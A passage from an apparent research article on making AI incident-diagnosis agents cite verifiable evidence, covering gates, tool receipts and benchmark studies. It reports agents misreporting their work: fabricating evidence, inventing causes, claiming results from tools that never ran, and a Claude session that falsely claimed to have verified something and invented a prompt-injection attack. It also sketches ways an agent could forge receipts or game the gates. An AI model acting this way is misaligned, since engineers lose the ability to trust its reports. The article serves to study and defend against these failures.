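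Misreading was common in all five models, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents' shared design is to blame. But the rates could also be similar because all five agents were language models working on the same incidents. They also describe the misreading as "a structural property of the generation process", which suggests a weakness of the models. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same model with a different agent design.

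Some developers let the model choose which telemetry to fetch, as Kim and colleagues did. Others have a program correlate the signals first and give the model a prepared selection. According to InfoQ (2026), both groups face the same difficulty when a diagnosis fails, because the error may come from poor reasoning or from the wrong evidence reaching the model. The alerts that Riddell and colleagues supplied resemble a prepared selection, and their agents still invented and misread data. Careful preparation alone therefore does not seem to be enough, at least for the older and mostly smaller models they tested.

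The telemetry an agent receives does affect its diagnosis, though. Riddell and colleagues withheld one type of telemetry at a time. Agents became worse at locating the fault without metrics, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points, and worse at naming its type without logs. But their full diagnoses usually improved without traces, by up to 7 points. The researchers saw agents fixate on the calls between services in the traces and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. If this fixation explains the improvement, a rule that made agents cite more telemetry could make some diagnoses worse.

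The controller in OpenRCA can also be wrong about where its evidence came from. In nearly a fifth of the steps that Kim and colleagues examined, the executor's code did something other than what the controller had requested. The controller could not detect this because it received only a summary. For example, if the shop's controller requested payment errors after 14:00, the executor might count errors for the whole day and return an accurate count for the wrong period.

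When Kim and colleagues gave the controller the code, its complete output and any error messages, such communication failures fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. This is evidence that including the query and its output in a citation helps even before anyone checks the citation. Final answers improved only slightly. Out of 41 banking incidents, fully correct diagnoses rose from zero to two for GPT-5 mini and from one to three for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

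### Invented causes

An agent can read all of its data correctly and still invent a causal link. In one example from the instructions to GPT-5, an agent claims that heavy disk use on a machine slowed the shipping service because the service runs on that machine. The disk use is real, but the map of the system shows that the service runs elsewhere. Riddell found such unsupported links in 60 to 84% of runs, even though GPT-5 was told to excuse any plausible speculation that fitted the alerts and the map. The low end comes from Plan-and-Execute and may not reflect better reasoning, because two of the small models hit execution errors in 77% and 87% of their Plan-and-Execute runs, and an unfinished diagnosis contains fewer claims to find fault with.

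A correct diagnosis can reveal little about the reasoning behind it, as results for the smaller of the two Qwen 3 models show. For each hypothesis, the agents had to state the route by which the fault had spread through the system. On the GAIA faults under ReAct, this model named the right component and type of fault among its three hypotheses in 29% of cases. In only 2% of cases did any of the three give a route that existed on the map, so an engineer following its explanation would have inspected connections that were not there. Across both datasets, the model used its tools to explore the map in just 23.4% of ReAct runs.

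A program can catch some invented causes by checking whether two components are connected, or whether the supposed cause came after its effect, an error that occurred at least once in 16 to 26% of runs. Riddell and colleagues recommend running such checks before anyone ranks or selects hypotheses. But a program cannot easily tell whether genuine evidence is sufficient, and relying on insufficient evidence was the most common failure in the study. If a payment server's memory use rises shortly before the timeouts, for example, the agent can cite a real metric with the right time and direction, even though the memory use may have nothing to do with the timeouts.

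Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on 1,079 expert-validated incidents in a system of 19 services with 50 GB of telemetry. Traversal, which sells AI agents for diagnosing failures, built the benchmark with researchers from Cornell Tech and Columbia University. The best models identified the right cause about 25% of the time and gave an implausible one in up to 40% of incidents.

The "up to 40%" figure may not describe the model that scored 25%, so the two cannot be added to show that the remaining 35% were plausible mistakes. In its summary, Traversal does not name the models or explain who decided that a cause was implausible. It also says that the gap in real operations is larger than the benchmark shows, but it sells a remedy and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Kim and colleagues found even lower accuracy on OpenRCA, so the problem is not limited to Traversal's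 benchmark. Plausible but wrong causes also matter, because an engineer will take longer to reject them than absurd ones.

It is easiest to invent a believable cause when little information contradicts it. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They deleted sentences that gave away the cause and used GPT-4.1 to condense the rest. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, then had to work out the cause from the title and condensed text, without any telemetry. One report describes a worldwide delay in Gmail deliveries in April 2022, caused by a configuration change that affected how Gmail handles traffic. A model might guess this because configuration changes often cause outages, but it cannot find the cause in a description of late and rejected emails.

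Any specific cause given for such an incident is a guess. Guessing was the task in this test, so a wrong answer does not count as a confabulated report. The same text would count as one if a monitoring agent sent it to an engineer as its finding. A citation requirement would quickly expose the problem, because the agent could cite only the incident report it was trying to explain.

CloudIR-Bench's scores do not measure how often the models invented a wrong cause. Tran and colleagues measured how closely each answer matched the official explanation in wording and meaning, and they warn that an answer can score well while naming the wrong cause. On the measure of meaning, the models' first choices scored between 77.5 and 82.0 for every model and every company's incidents. One of the wording scores also looks miscalculated. The best of five answers should never score below the first, but for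 GPT-5.2 on Azure incidents the score falls from 1.57 to 0.55.

### Alarms on a healthy system

All four studies start from a real failure, so there was a problem to report even when an agent invented evidence or causes. An agent that always said "something is broken" would have had a precision of 100%. The studies measure how well an agent explains a fault and cannot show how often it would raise a false alarm.

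The instructions also gave the agents little room to decline to name a cause, because Riddell and colleagues told them that a fault had occurred and asked for its three most likely causes. The tests with outdated bug reports showed that a model is more likely to act on a supposed fault when the wording implies one, and less likely when it is allowed to do nothing. Agents allowed to answer "the data do not show the cause" might have invented less, but they might also have given up on faults they could have found.

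A researcher could measure false alarms by giving agents telemetry from hours without a fault, asking whether anything needs attention, and counting the problems they report. Gloaguen and colleagues came closer to this by giving agents outdated bug reports, but their agents worked on code rather than telemetry, and each began with a description of a specific bug.

The missing false-alarm rate matters because most systems are healthy most of the time. Suppose the shop's agent checks the telemetry once an hour, and 10 of 1,000 checks coincide with a real fault. The agent reports all ten, but it also reports a problem in 5% of the 990 healthy hours, which adds about 50 false alarms. Only one report in six is then real. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about half the reports would be real. An agent that invents evidence in 44% of its diagnoses when told that there is a fault could have a false-alarm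 rate above or below these figures.

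## What the agent must cite before it files a report

To meet a citation requirement, a monitoring agent attaches an evidence record to every claim in its report. The record contains the source, identifier, time, query and the output the query returned. An engineer or a program can then repeat the query and compare its output with the recorded one.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 operations systems built on language models, recommends that each fact come with the component and signal it concerns, a time range, a baseline, the source query, a confidence level and a link to the original record. A confidence level supplied by the agent itself is the least useful of these as evidence. AWS's guide for developers, *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, warns that models sound confident about their own output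 even when they have made it up.

### The five fields

| Field | Error it excludes | How a program can test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | A claim based on no telemetry, or on another agent's notes | Look it up in a list of accepted sources | Whether the source is complete and correct |
| Identifier (host, trace, log line, commit) | An invented alert, machine or event | Look it up in the source | Whether that entry has to do with the fault |
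| Timestamp or window, with time zone | Evidence from a different incident | Check that the zone is there and the records fall inside the window | Whether the agent searched the right period |
| Query as run | A number that nobody can trace or recalculate | Compare it with the tool's own log, or run it again | Whether it was the right query for the claim |
| Output returned | Values that the agent misremembered or made up | Compare it with the stored or repeated output | Whether the output bears out the claim |

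The source field matters most when agents read each other's work. A list of accepted sources that includes only telemetry the agents cannot write to can keep them from citing something like the empty mailing-list file in the AI Village. Agents may still use tickets and memory notes to decide where to look. AWS recommends storing the result of the grounding check with each memory entry so that later readers can see what the entry was based on.

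The identifier has to be as specific as the data allow. A log line or a trace can have its own ID, whereas a metric has only a name and labels such as the service and region. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a Wi-Fi fault diagnosis system that checks whether the frames a model cites by number are in the recording.

Different tools often record timestamps in different time zones. If the deployment log is in Paris time, an entry at 14:04 in October is 12:04 UTC. If the error log is in UTC, a deployment that seems to come a minute before the errors actually came about two hours before them. Even a correct timestamp does not show that the agent searched the right period. Logz.io's *Part II: Inside Alert AI Analysis* (2026), which describes the company's commercial monitoring agent, acknowledges that an agent that searches the wrong window can ground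 its claims faithfully in the wrong data.

A demonstration by Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, shows why the query belongs in the record. Its standard agent reported a failure rate of about 38% for a checkout service. The agent had divided 2,043 failures by 5,331 successes instead of by all 7,374 requests, which would have given 27.7%. Both counts were real, and without a query next to the figure, a reader had no quick way to find the mistake.

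The output field is there to stop the agent from paraphrasing. A medical diagnosis system in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) accepts a quotation only if it exactly matches a passage in the patient's evidence. Numbers also need to match the source exactly. Logz.io describes analyses that cite real data points correctly but invent smooth values between them, and checking only the citations would miss the invented values.

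### A worked example

Suppose that on another afternoon the online shop's agent wants to report: "Checkout errors rose at 14:05 UTC because of the payment deployment." This is one sentence, but it contains three claims. The first is about a metric:

```
Claim 1     The checkout error rate rose at 14:05 UTC.
Source      production metrics
Identifier  error_rate, service = checkout
Window      6 October 2026, 14:01 to 14:07 UTC
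Query       error_rate where service = checkout, per minute
Output      14:01 0.4%   14:02 0.5%   14:03 0.4%   14:04 0.4%
            14:05 5.8%   14:06 6.3%   14:07 6.1%
```

A program can rerun this query and compare the seven values. They support the claim, but they only show a rise over the previous four minutes. If the rate jumps every day at this time, the record would not show it, so Zhao and colleagues ask for a baseline.

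The second claim is easy to overlook, because the phrase "the payment deployment" takes for granted that there was one:

```
Claim 2     A new version of the payment service went live at 14:04 UTC.
Source      production deployment log
Identifier  deployment 5512, commit 9c41e7a
Window      6 October 2026, 13:30 to 14:10 UTC
Query       deployments where service = payment
Output      14:04:20  payment  2.8.0 > 2.8.1  9c41e7a  succeeded
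```

This record is also sound. The query shows that the agent searched only for payment deployments, which the agent's sentence did not mention. The agent would therefore have missed a change to the database or the checkout page in the same half hour.

```
Claim 3     The payment deployment caused the checkout errors.
Record      none
```

The agent could copy the first two records under the third claim, and both would be genuine, but they show only that the errors began shortly after the deployment. Riddell and colleagues gave their grader a checklist for deciding whether evidence is sufficient, which includes the order of events, a mechanism, and whether the evidence separates this cause from other possible causes. The two records establish only the order of events. *OOM-RL II* (2026), on diagnosing systems that AI agents have built and keep changing, is stricter. It argues that a causal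 claim needs a defined intervention and a comparison, even when the factual records are complete.

Elastic built its demonstration around almost the same situation. A new version of the checkout service went out in the minute the errors began, but the errors came from a currency service that was refusing requests because its exchange rates were out of date. The standard agent found the currency service, but over three runs it also invented three different ways the deployment could have caused the errors, including a restart of the currency service that appears nowhere in the telemetry.

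Elastic then gave an agent a query that compares the old and new versions of a service. The new version had failed on 27.2% of requests and the old one on 28.2%, with about 3,700 requests each, so the deployment had not caused the problem. The shop's agent could run the same comparison between payment versions 2.8.0 and 2.8.1 and cite the result for its third claim. This works only while both versions are serving customers. If the shop replaced every copy at once, the agent would need other evidence, such as the change in the error rate after an engineer restores the old version.

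### Three places to enforce the rule

The easiest place to require citations is the prompt. *ASTRA* (2026), a system that analyses support tickets for wireless network equipment, instructs its log-reading model to quote at least one log line for every finding and never to invent details. This takes a few lines of text and no extra software. However, nothing happens if the model ignores the instruction. Kim and colleagues warned agents about common mistakes, and the agents acknowledged the warnings but made the mistakes anyway. Anthropic also notes in its documentation that a model asked for a structured answer is unlikely to cite anything unless the prompt asks for citations within that structure.

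Elastic's second agent had to name the tool behind every number and give a trace ID and a document ID for every claim about the cause, and its report did both. But an agent with the same custom tools and only a one-line prompt also ruled out the deployment as the cause every time. The better diagnosis therefore seems to have come mostly from the tools, while the citation rule made the diagnosis easier to check.

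A developer can instead make the evidence record a required field in the output format. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* says that the feature guarantees a response with every required field. The agent then can't omit the record, but it can still fill it with anything. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to fit the format, so it may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to that format. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice form from empty input. The user could not reproduce this through the API, so the post is weak evidence, but an agent that must supply a trace ID and has none is in a similar position. Developers can allow the value "null" in that field so that the agent isn't forced to invent an ID.

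The third place is a gate, a program outside the model that checks the report before anyone receives it. In the shop, the gate would look up deployment 5512, rerun both queries over the same windows, and compare the results with the recorded outputs. It would then accept the report, reject it, or return it with a list of errors. The workflow in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) returns a faulty diagnosis to the model only once. Such a limit seems sensible, since a model with unlimited attempts could keep trying identifiers until one passed.

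A gate can also check a report against stored tool results instead of rerunning the query. Logz.io's software stores every tool result outside the model under a short ID, which the agent has to cite. Ordinary code then checks that the ID exists, that the tool call returned data, and that the numbers in the report match the stored result. If the agent claims to have found the root cause without any supporting findings, the code changes the verdict to "insufficient data". Logz.io first runs each check without letting it alter reports, to measure how it behaves, but has not published how often the checks find anything. In other designs, the tool software signs each result, which produces a tool receipt.

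Logz.io also removes the citations before the engineer sees the report and keeps them for its own checks. This makes the report easier to read, but the engineer has to trust the gate. Elastic's report prints the trace ID, so a reader can open the trace and see the three error messages in order. An engineer who suspects that a citation is genuine but irrelevant needs a trace ID like Elastic's.

Of the three, only the gate can stop a false record from an agent that ignores its instructions. The prompt and the required field are still useful because they help produce records in the predictable format the gate needs. AWS advises checking a claim before it enters an agent's memory, which for the shop means placing the gate before the ticket system.

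### What the agent may file without a finding

The coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested did better once they were allowed to abstain. Without that option, a citation requirement would make a monitoring agent worse off, because an agent that found no problem would have to invent evidence as well as a problem. The agent therefore has to be allowed to answer "No problem found" and have that count as completing the task.

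An all-clear report also needs an evidence record. Otherwise an agent could avoid all work by reporting that everything is fine. The record should list the searches the agent made, the periods they covered and what they returned. Showing that no error occurred is harder than citing one, because a search can return nothing even when there was an error. Elastic's agent ruled out a database failure because it found no database errors in the checkout logs. The tool it cited returns at most the five latest errors in the period. The conclusion was correct in the demonstration, but five records out of about two thousand are poor evidence that there were no database errors.

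Zhao and colleagues want systems to record missing observations explicitly. Otherwise, they point out, a component with many sensors looks more suspicious than one with few, only because it produces more evidence. The Wi-Fi system goes furthest, requiring the model to support even a verdict of "insufficient evidence" by citing the frames or gaps that show the recording is incomplete.

The agent needs another output for the deployment claim in the shop, "suspected, not verified". The deployment may well be the cause, and an engineer would want to know about it. If the agent can file only verified claims, it has to withhold a useful suspicion or present it as a finding. *Verify by Doing* (2026), whose agents compare candidate solutions to a task, lets the model mark a claim as "unknown" and enter "none" as the evidence. A suspicion is more useful if the agent adds the observation that would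 confirm it or rule it out, which in the shop is the error rate for each payment version.

Elastic's second agent had a separate field for gaps like this. The exchange rates were already 1,127 seconds old when the first error occurred, and no log recorded why they had stopped updating. The standard agent had invented a restart to explain it. The second agent left the cause open, so the next step was to check the job that fetches the rates.

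Suspicions should not reach people the same way findings do. If both wake an engineer at night, the agent can get around the citation requirement by labeling every unsupported claim a suspicion.

### Evidence first or claim first

An agent can gather evidence before it writes its claims, or write the claims first and then look for support. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation with sources, calls these post-retrieval and post-generation attribution. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, suggests both. A developer can tell the model to extract exact quotations first and base its analysis only on them, or to draft the text, look for a quotation to support each claim, and delete any claim that it can't find one for.

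Writing the claim first is risky in monitoring because telemetry from a large system nearly always contains something unusual. An agent that has already blamed the payment deployment can probably find a metric that moved at about the right time. The record will be genuine, even though the agent chose it to fit the claim. An agent that starts from the data can also pick the wrong metric, but it has less reason to ignore metrics that suggest another cause.

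Still, an agent needs some idea of what to look for, and it can start from a hypothesis if the search can refute it. Elastic's instructions require at least three possible causes and, for each, the observation that would prove it wrong. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sports data and applies a similar rule when diagnosing its own mistakes. The agent inspects the original output, then records the values it expects from the faulty query and from a corrected one before running both. If the hypothesis is wrong, the actual values won't match the expected ones.

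Developers can also build the order into the output format. OpenAI's software produces fields in the order the format lists them, and Logz.io puts the evidence fields before the verdict so that the model has to write them first. It is unclear how much this helps, because Logz.io doesn't compare it with the opposite order. Jin and Chen found that asking for an explanation changed a model's verdict even when the verdict came first, so field order is not the only influence on the answer. The method in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) separates the search from the answer more completely. Once the agent has finished searching, a separate call to the model answers from only the question and the retrieved text, without the agent's earlier reasoning and any mistakes in it.

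### EviRCA: evidence extraction without a language model

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) took the evidence-first order further. In this root cause analysis system, ordinary code finds the anomalies, and a language model then decides which of them is the cause.

The code calculates what is normal for each metric over the whole day. It sorts the metrics by their typical pattern, because a metric that usually stays near zero needs a different test from one that is always close to its maximum. An anomaly counts only if it is large and lasts for several measurements in a row. Other detectors look for slow or failed calls in the traces and for telltale bursts of messages in the logs. The code puts each anomaly on an "evidence card" with the component, the type of resource, the time it began, the supporting measurements and possible causes. If several programs on one machine slow down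 together, the code adds a card for the machine.

The model receives the cards and seven tools for reading more detail, such as a metric's values over time or a sample of log lines. It cannot write code or search the full telemetry. When it submits an answer, the software takes the time of the fault from the card, so the model cannot miscalculate it.

In one example, the code produced six cards for a half-hour window in a telecom system. Two databases had shown brief spikes just after 04:00, but customers were not affected until 04:19, so the model ruled them out. One program had become 3.9 times slower, and its processor use had been high since 04:19. A neighbouring program on the same machine was healthy, which made a fault in the machine less likely. The model correctly chose the slow program and named a processor fault.

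Wang and colleagues tested the system on the same 335 OpenRCA incidents that Kim and colleagues used. The table shows the share of incidents in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every part of the answer right. RCA-Agent lets the model write its own code to search the telemetry. Oracle Sampling gives it a sample of the metrics that engineers selected as most informative.

| System | EviRCA | RCA-Agent | Oracle Sampling |
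|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 52.2% | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Telecom | 62.7% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Market (online shop) | 29.7% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| All incidents | 43.9% | 13.1% | 14.6% |

With a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, EviRCA reached 40.6% overall, while neither alternative exceeded 15.2%. EviRCA also used about 102,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) for a Bank incident, compared with 1.53 million for RCA-Agent.

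Separating extraction from reasoning accounts for only part of this large gain. EviRCA also has better anomaly detectors than its rivals and relies on a handwritten description of each system's structure. Its accuracy depends heavily on the extraction stage, and removing the traces from that stage cut accuracy on Telecom by 45.1 percentage points.

The model cannot recover a faulty component that the code leaves out of the evidence. The component was missing in 89.6% of the Market incidents with network faults that EviRCA got wrong, but in only 22.5% of all its failures on incidents with a single fault. In most of the other failures, the evidence included the right component, but the model chose a different one or named the wrong reason. It could have cited a genuine card for many of these wrong answers.

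Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the model stated something absent from the cards, so the results do not show how much the design reduces confabulation. They also tested it only on windows that contained a fault, and they gave the system the number of faults in advance. When no anomaly is strong enough for a card, the code passes on the closest weaker leads so that the model never receives an empty list. This makes sense in a benchmark where something is always broken, but on a healthy system the model would receive leads every time even though nothing was wrong.

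### The argument in four premises

The case for a citation requirement is that it should stop confabulated reports without stopping real ones. It rests on four premises:

1. A confabulated problem has no record behind it.
2. The agent cannot supply a false record without detection.
3. A genuine record that the agent cites for a claim supports that claim.
4. Real problems leave records that the agent can find.

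If the first three hold, a confabulated report cannot pass the gate, because the agent has no true record to cite, cannot forge one, and cannot substitute an unrelated one. The fourth ensures that the agent can still report a real problem.

The first premise is plausible because software writes telemetry in response to what happens in the system. If the shop's search page never went down, nothing would have triggered a component to log the failure. The second is plausible because another program runs the agent's tools and can keep its own copy of each query and result, which the agent cannot change.

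A specific citation is hard to misuse, which supports the third premise. An agent that has to produce a particular log line and the query that found it cannot rely on a vague reference to "the logs", and a mismatch between the line and the claim should be easy to see. The fourth premise is supported by the fact that companies collect telemetry to find faults. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, logs preserve the order of symptoms, the meaning of errors and the local context of each component, which engineers can use to connect an observation to a possible cause.

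## Checking that the cited evidence exists

The case for a citation requirement assumes that any false record an agent supplies will be detected. A model can easily write that it ran a command when it did not. The blogger therealjhuber, in *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up*, gives an example from the early hours of 30 May 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was helping him build an app.

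In a note on a code change, the model wrote that it had come across a prompt-injection attempt (text planted in data to make a model follow an attacker's instructions). It added that the text was not in the actual file, "verified via git show", a command that displays stored versions of files. Two minutes later it withdrew the note because a search for such text had found nothing. Twelve minutes after that, it reported the same attack again, this time writing out the attacker's command, and asked the user what to do. He chose to investigate, and when he asked whether the attack was real, the model replied that it had invented it.

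The user next asked Claude for handover notes and told it not to hallucinate in them. Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers. When it reread the notes, it noticed that the command had returned an empty list.

This is a single, unchecked report. Claude narrated much of it and extracted the quotations from its own transcript, so the main source is the model that had been inventing things. The post does not establish whether Claude ever ran `git show`. The user advises others to ask for the command and its output. He says this exposed every invention, but by his own account Claude caught two of the three itself.

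A gate with its own log of the session could have tested all three statements by checking whether the model ran `git show`, searching the tool outputs for the attacker's command, and comparing the empty list with the numbers in the notes.

### Results from tools that never ran

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined how often agents report a tool's result without running any tool. It tested 13 models, most of them now old, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. A simple rule flagged answers that stated a result although no tool had returned one. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 38.5%. The rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

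The program that ran the agents caused much of the problem. In 469 runs of the commercial models, no tool ran, and in 462 of these the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The program accepted the answer and ended the task before running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program but in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. A developer can therefore prevent many invented results by making the model wait after each request. Claude's troubles in the blogger's account began similarly. It sent the command to merge a change together with the command to fetch the reviewer's verdict, so the merge went through before Claude could see that the reviewer had blocked it.

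People who see only the answer do not reliably notice that a tool never ran. In Gurram's study, three annotators judged answers against a short description of each task, without the correct tool results. They disagreed with an automatic check of the logs in 18 cases, and in eight of these they accepted a plausible result from an agent that had called no tool.

These rates measure how often agents invent results. Riddell studied a task closer to monitoring and found that agents fabricated evidence in about half of their diagnoses, but those agents described their evidence in free text. Neither study measured how often an agent makes up a query or an identifier when a report has to contain one.

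### How a tool receipt works

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's answers against tool receipts, which are written and signed by the software that runs the tools. The system uses hashes and signatures. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. A signature is a short string that the software computes from the receipt and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the signature by recomputing it. The model never receives the key, so it cannot produce a valid signature.

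The system works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime (the program around the model) runs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, a hash of the input and a hash of the output. It also records the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as names or prices.
3. The runtime signs the receipt, stores it, and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's ID.
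4. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with a receipt ID and a type, such as direct tool output, inference, or absence of results.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.
6. The user sees the answer with a label that shows how well the receipts support it.

In the online shop, the receipt for a log search might look like this:

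```
Receipt      r-2291
Tool         log search
Input hash   5d0e...
Output hash  b71a...
Count        3
Facts        service = payment, message = timed out
Time         14:06:12 UTC
Signature    e93c...
```

If the agent cites receipt r-2292 and the runtime never issued it, the lookup fails. If the agent cites r-2291 for a claim of 30 errors, the claim does not match the count in the receipt. A report of "no errors" fails too, because the checking program accepts a claim of absence only if the count is zero.

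When the agent makes an inference, the program checks only that the facts behind it are in the receipt. If the agent infers from timeouts that the payment service is overloaded, the program can confirm that the timeouts occurred and label the overload as the agent's own conclusion.

### What the receipts caught

To test the system, Basu built 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Each had a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's response. The responses in 600 scenarios were correct, and Basu inserted an error into each of the other 1,200, with 200 errors of each type:

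| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as a different name or price | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| Web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses, or about 24 of the 600. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The best of the other methods tested, a classifier that looked for signs of made-up content in the response, caught 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct responses.

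The first row of the table is puzzling because Basu inserted these errors by adding the IDs of calls that did not exist, and looking up such an ID should fail every time. Basu calls this check deterministic but does not explain the missing 5.8%. Missing tags could be the cause, because without a tag the program has to recognise from ordinary prose that a sentence refers to a tool call. But Basu also writes that the system can detect invented calls without tags.

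Other figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which fits its results by language. But the six types of error were equally common, and their detection rates average only 87%. None of the six percentages corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 200. They could be averages over repeated runs, but Basu does not mention any. The results suggest that receipts catch most of these kinds of error, but the decimals deserve little weight.

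The system relies on the model to add the tags. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for openly available models. The system treats an untagged response as having no evidence. This caution seems justified. In the experiment on failed tools, Sethi and colleagues required a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded, and 45.8 to 49.1% of the responses that omitted it contained a made-up value. Making the tag a required field in a monitoring agent's output format would prevent most omissions.

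A more basic weakness is that Basu inserted the errors rather than collecting them from real agents. A nonexistent ID is an easy error to define, but Claude's note about the prompt injection contained no ID, only the name of a real command and a claim about what it had shown. Basu acknowledges that natural errors may be subtler and differently distributed, so the detection rates may not carry over to a working agent.

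### False reports with genuine receipts

In Basu's design, the printed signature formula covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. This contradicts the text, according to which changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. Under this formula, someone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 30, or alter the extracted facts, without invalidating the signature. The model normally can't edit the receipts, but a monitoring agent with broad access to a server might be able to. A simple fix would be for the runtime to sign every field, or for the checking program to recount the results from a stored copy of the output, whose hash the signature does cover.

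An agent can also obtain a genuine receipt for something it invented. Suppose the shop's agent may run any shell command. It could run `echo "payment timed out"`, which prints those words, and receive a valid receipt for the output. It could get the same result by writing the words to a file and then reading it. The signature would be correct both times, because it shows that the tool ran, not that the output came from telemetry. The gate therefore needs the list of accepted sources as well as the receipt, and for a general tool such as a shell it also has to inspect the command.

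Even an honest agent can get a misleading receipt if something alters its command on the way to the tool. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from real work sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code's command tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences (backslash codes for special characters) or long text. When it changed backslashes, the wrong command ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten agent programs measured in the paper changed some calls.

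A lost backslash can make a monitoring agent miss a fault. The shop's agent might search the logs for `timed out after \d+ ms`, where `\d` stands for any digit. If the backslash is lost before the command reaches the search program, the program looks for the letter d and finds nothing. The receipt then records zero results, and the agent's report of "no timeouts" passes the check. The receipt can expose this error only if it records the command the search program received, which may differ from the one the model wrote. Anyone investigating a failure afterwards needs the same record. Yang and colleagues found that judging failures from the agent's transcript attributed 95.1% of them to the model, although altered commands had caused more than half.

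A receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. If the shop keeps its citations and its log of tool calls separately, a genuine record from yesterday's outage could appear under a claim about today's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a receipt designed to prevent this. It records where the claim stands in the agent's answer, the exact passage of the source, the version of the source, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that answer. A further hash covers all of these together, so replacing any part changes that hash.

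In testing, the design detected 1,275 of 1,280 alterations to valid receipts, such as moving a receipt from one run to another. The combined receipt detected 99.2% of the cases in which a receipt had moved to a different claim, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary citation and an activity log that shared a run number. The design protects a report against later tampering and mix-ups, but an agent that chooses an irrelevant source from the start still gets a valid receipt.

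All these designs rely on the software that runs the tools and records the results. If that software records something false, the false record will still have a valid signature. A receipt also cannot show whether the agent chose the right query or time period.

### Running the query again

A gate can also check a record by rerunning the cited query, as in the shop example. This needs no signature and works even if nobody recorded the original call.

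Rerunning a query shows what the source contains, but not whether the agent ever looked at it. If the shop's agent correctly guesses that a disk is full and invents a matching query and output, the rerun will confirm the guess. Receipts would expose the invented query, because the runtime never ran it.

A rerun can also give a different answer because the source has changed. Gurram repeated 10,396 stored tool calls and got the original results every time, apart from dates that depended on when the tool ran. These simulated tools always return the same output for the same input. The check excluded the calendar tool, because several agents used the same calendar at once and its contents could change between calls. Telemetry can also change between queries, because log lines can arrive late and companies delete old data to save space. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the agent invented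 anything. A sensible gate would first compare the report with the stored output, then rerun the query to see whether the source has changed.

Hu and colleagues found that rechecking a saved record took 1.31 milliseconds, while running the whole agent again took 16.88 seconds. A monitoring gate has to repeat only the cited queries, which should usually be much faster than repeating the whole run. Their reruns rarely differed from the originals. Under their strictest policy, 15 of 7,650 runs did, seven of them because a tool or its environment had behaved differently. But they had frozen the documents that the agents searched, which isn't possible with the data of a running shop.

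If a company buys an agent that runs its own tools on someone else's servers, the company's software can't issue receipts for those tools, so the only option is to repeat the agent's work. Basu's system does this by opening every web address the agent cites and redoing its calculations. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, and rate limits, blocked connections and changed pages can interfere. Basu says these problems are why invented sources had the lowest detection rate in the table.

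### Whether receipts make agents more accurate

Detecting false records is useful, but the requirement is meant to make reports more reliable. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this by running the same unnamed model on 2,550 tasks, three times each, under five policies. They kept the prompt, tools and limits the same, and the tasks included conflicting sources, empty results and tool errors. A false acceptance is an unsupported claim that the system accepts as supported.

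| Policy | Tasks solved | False acceptances | Tool calls per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No receipts | 71.4% | 28.8% | 7.86 | 19.4 |
| Receipt for the final claim | 71.1% | 25.2% | 7.88 | 20.2 |
| Receipt for every action that makes a claim | 72.1% | 19.1% | 7.91 | 20.7 |
| Receipts, and stop once a passage seems to support the claim | 73.1% | 12.0% | 5.34 | 15.7 |
| The same, with a check for conflicts | 72.8% | 6.2% | 5.46 | 16.3 |

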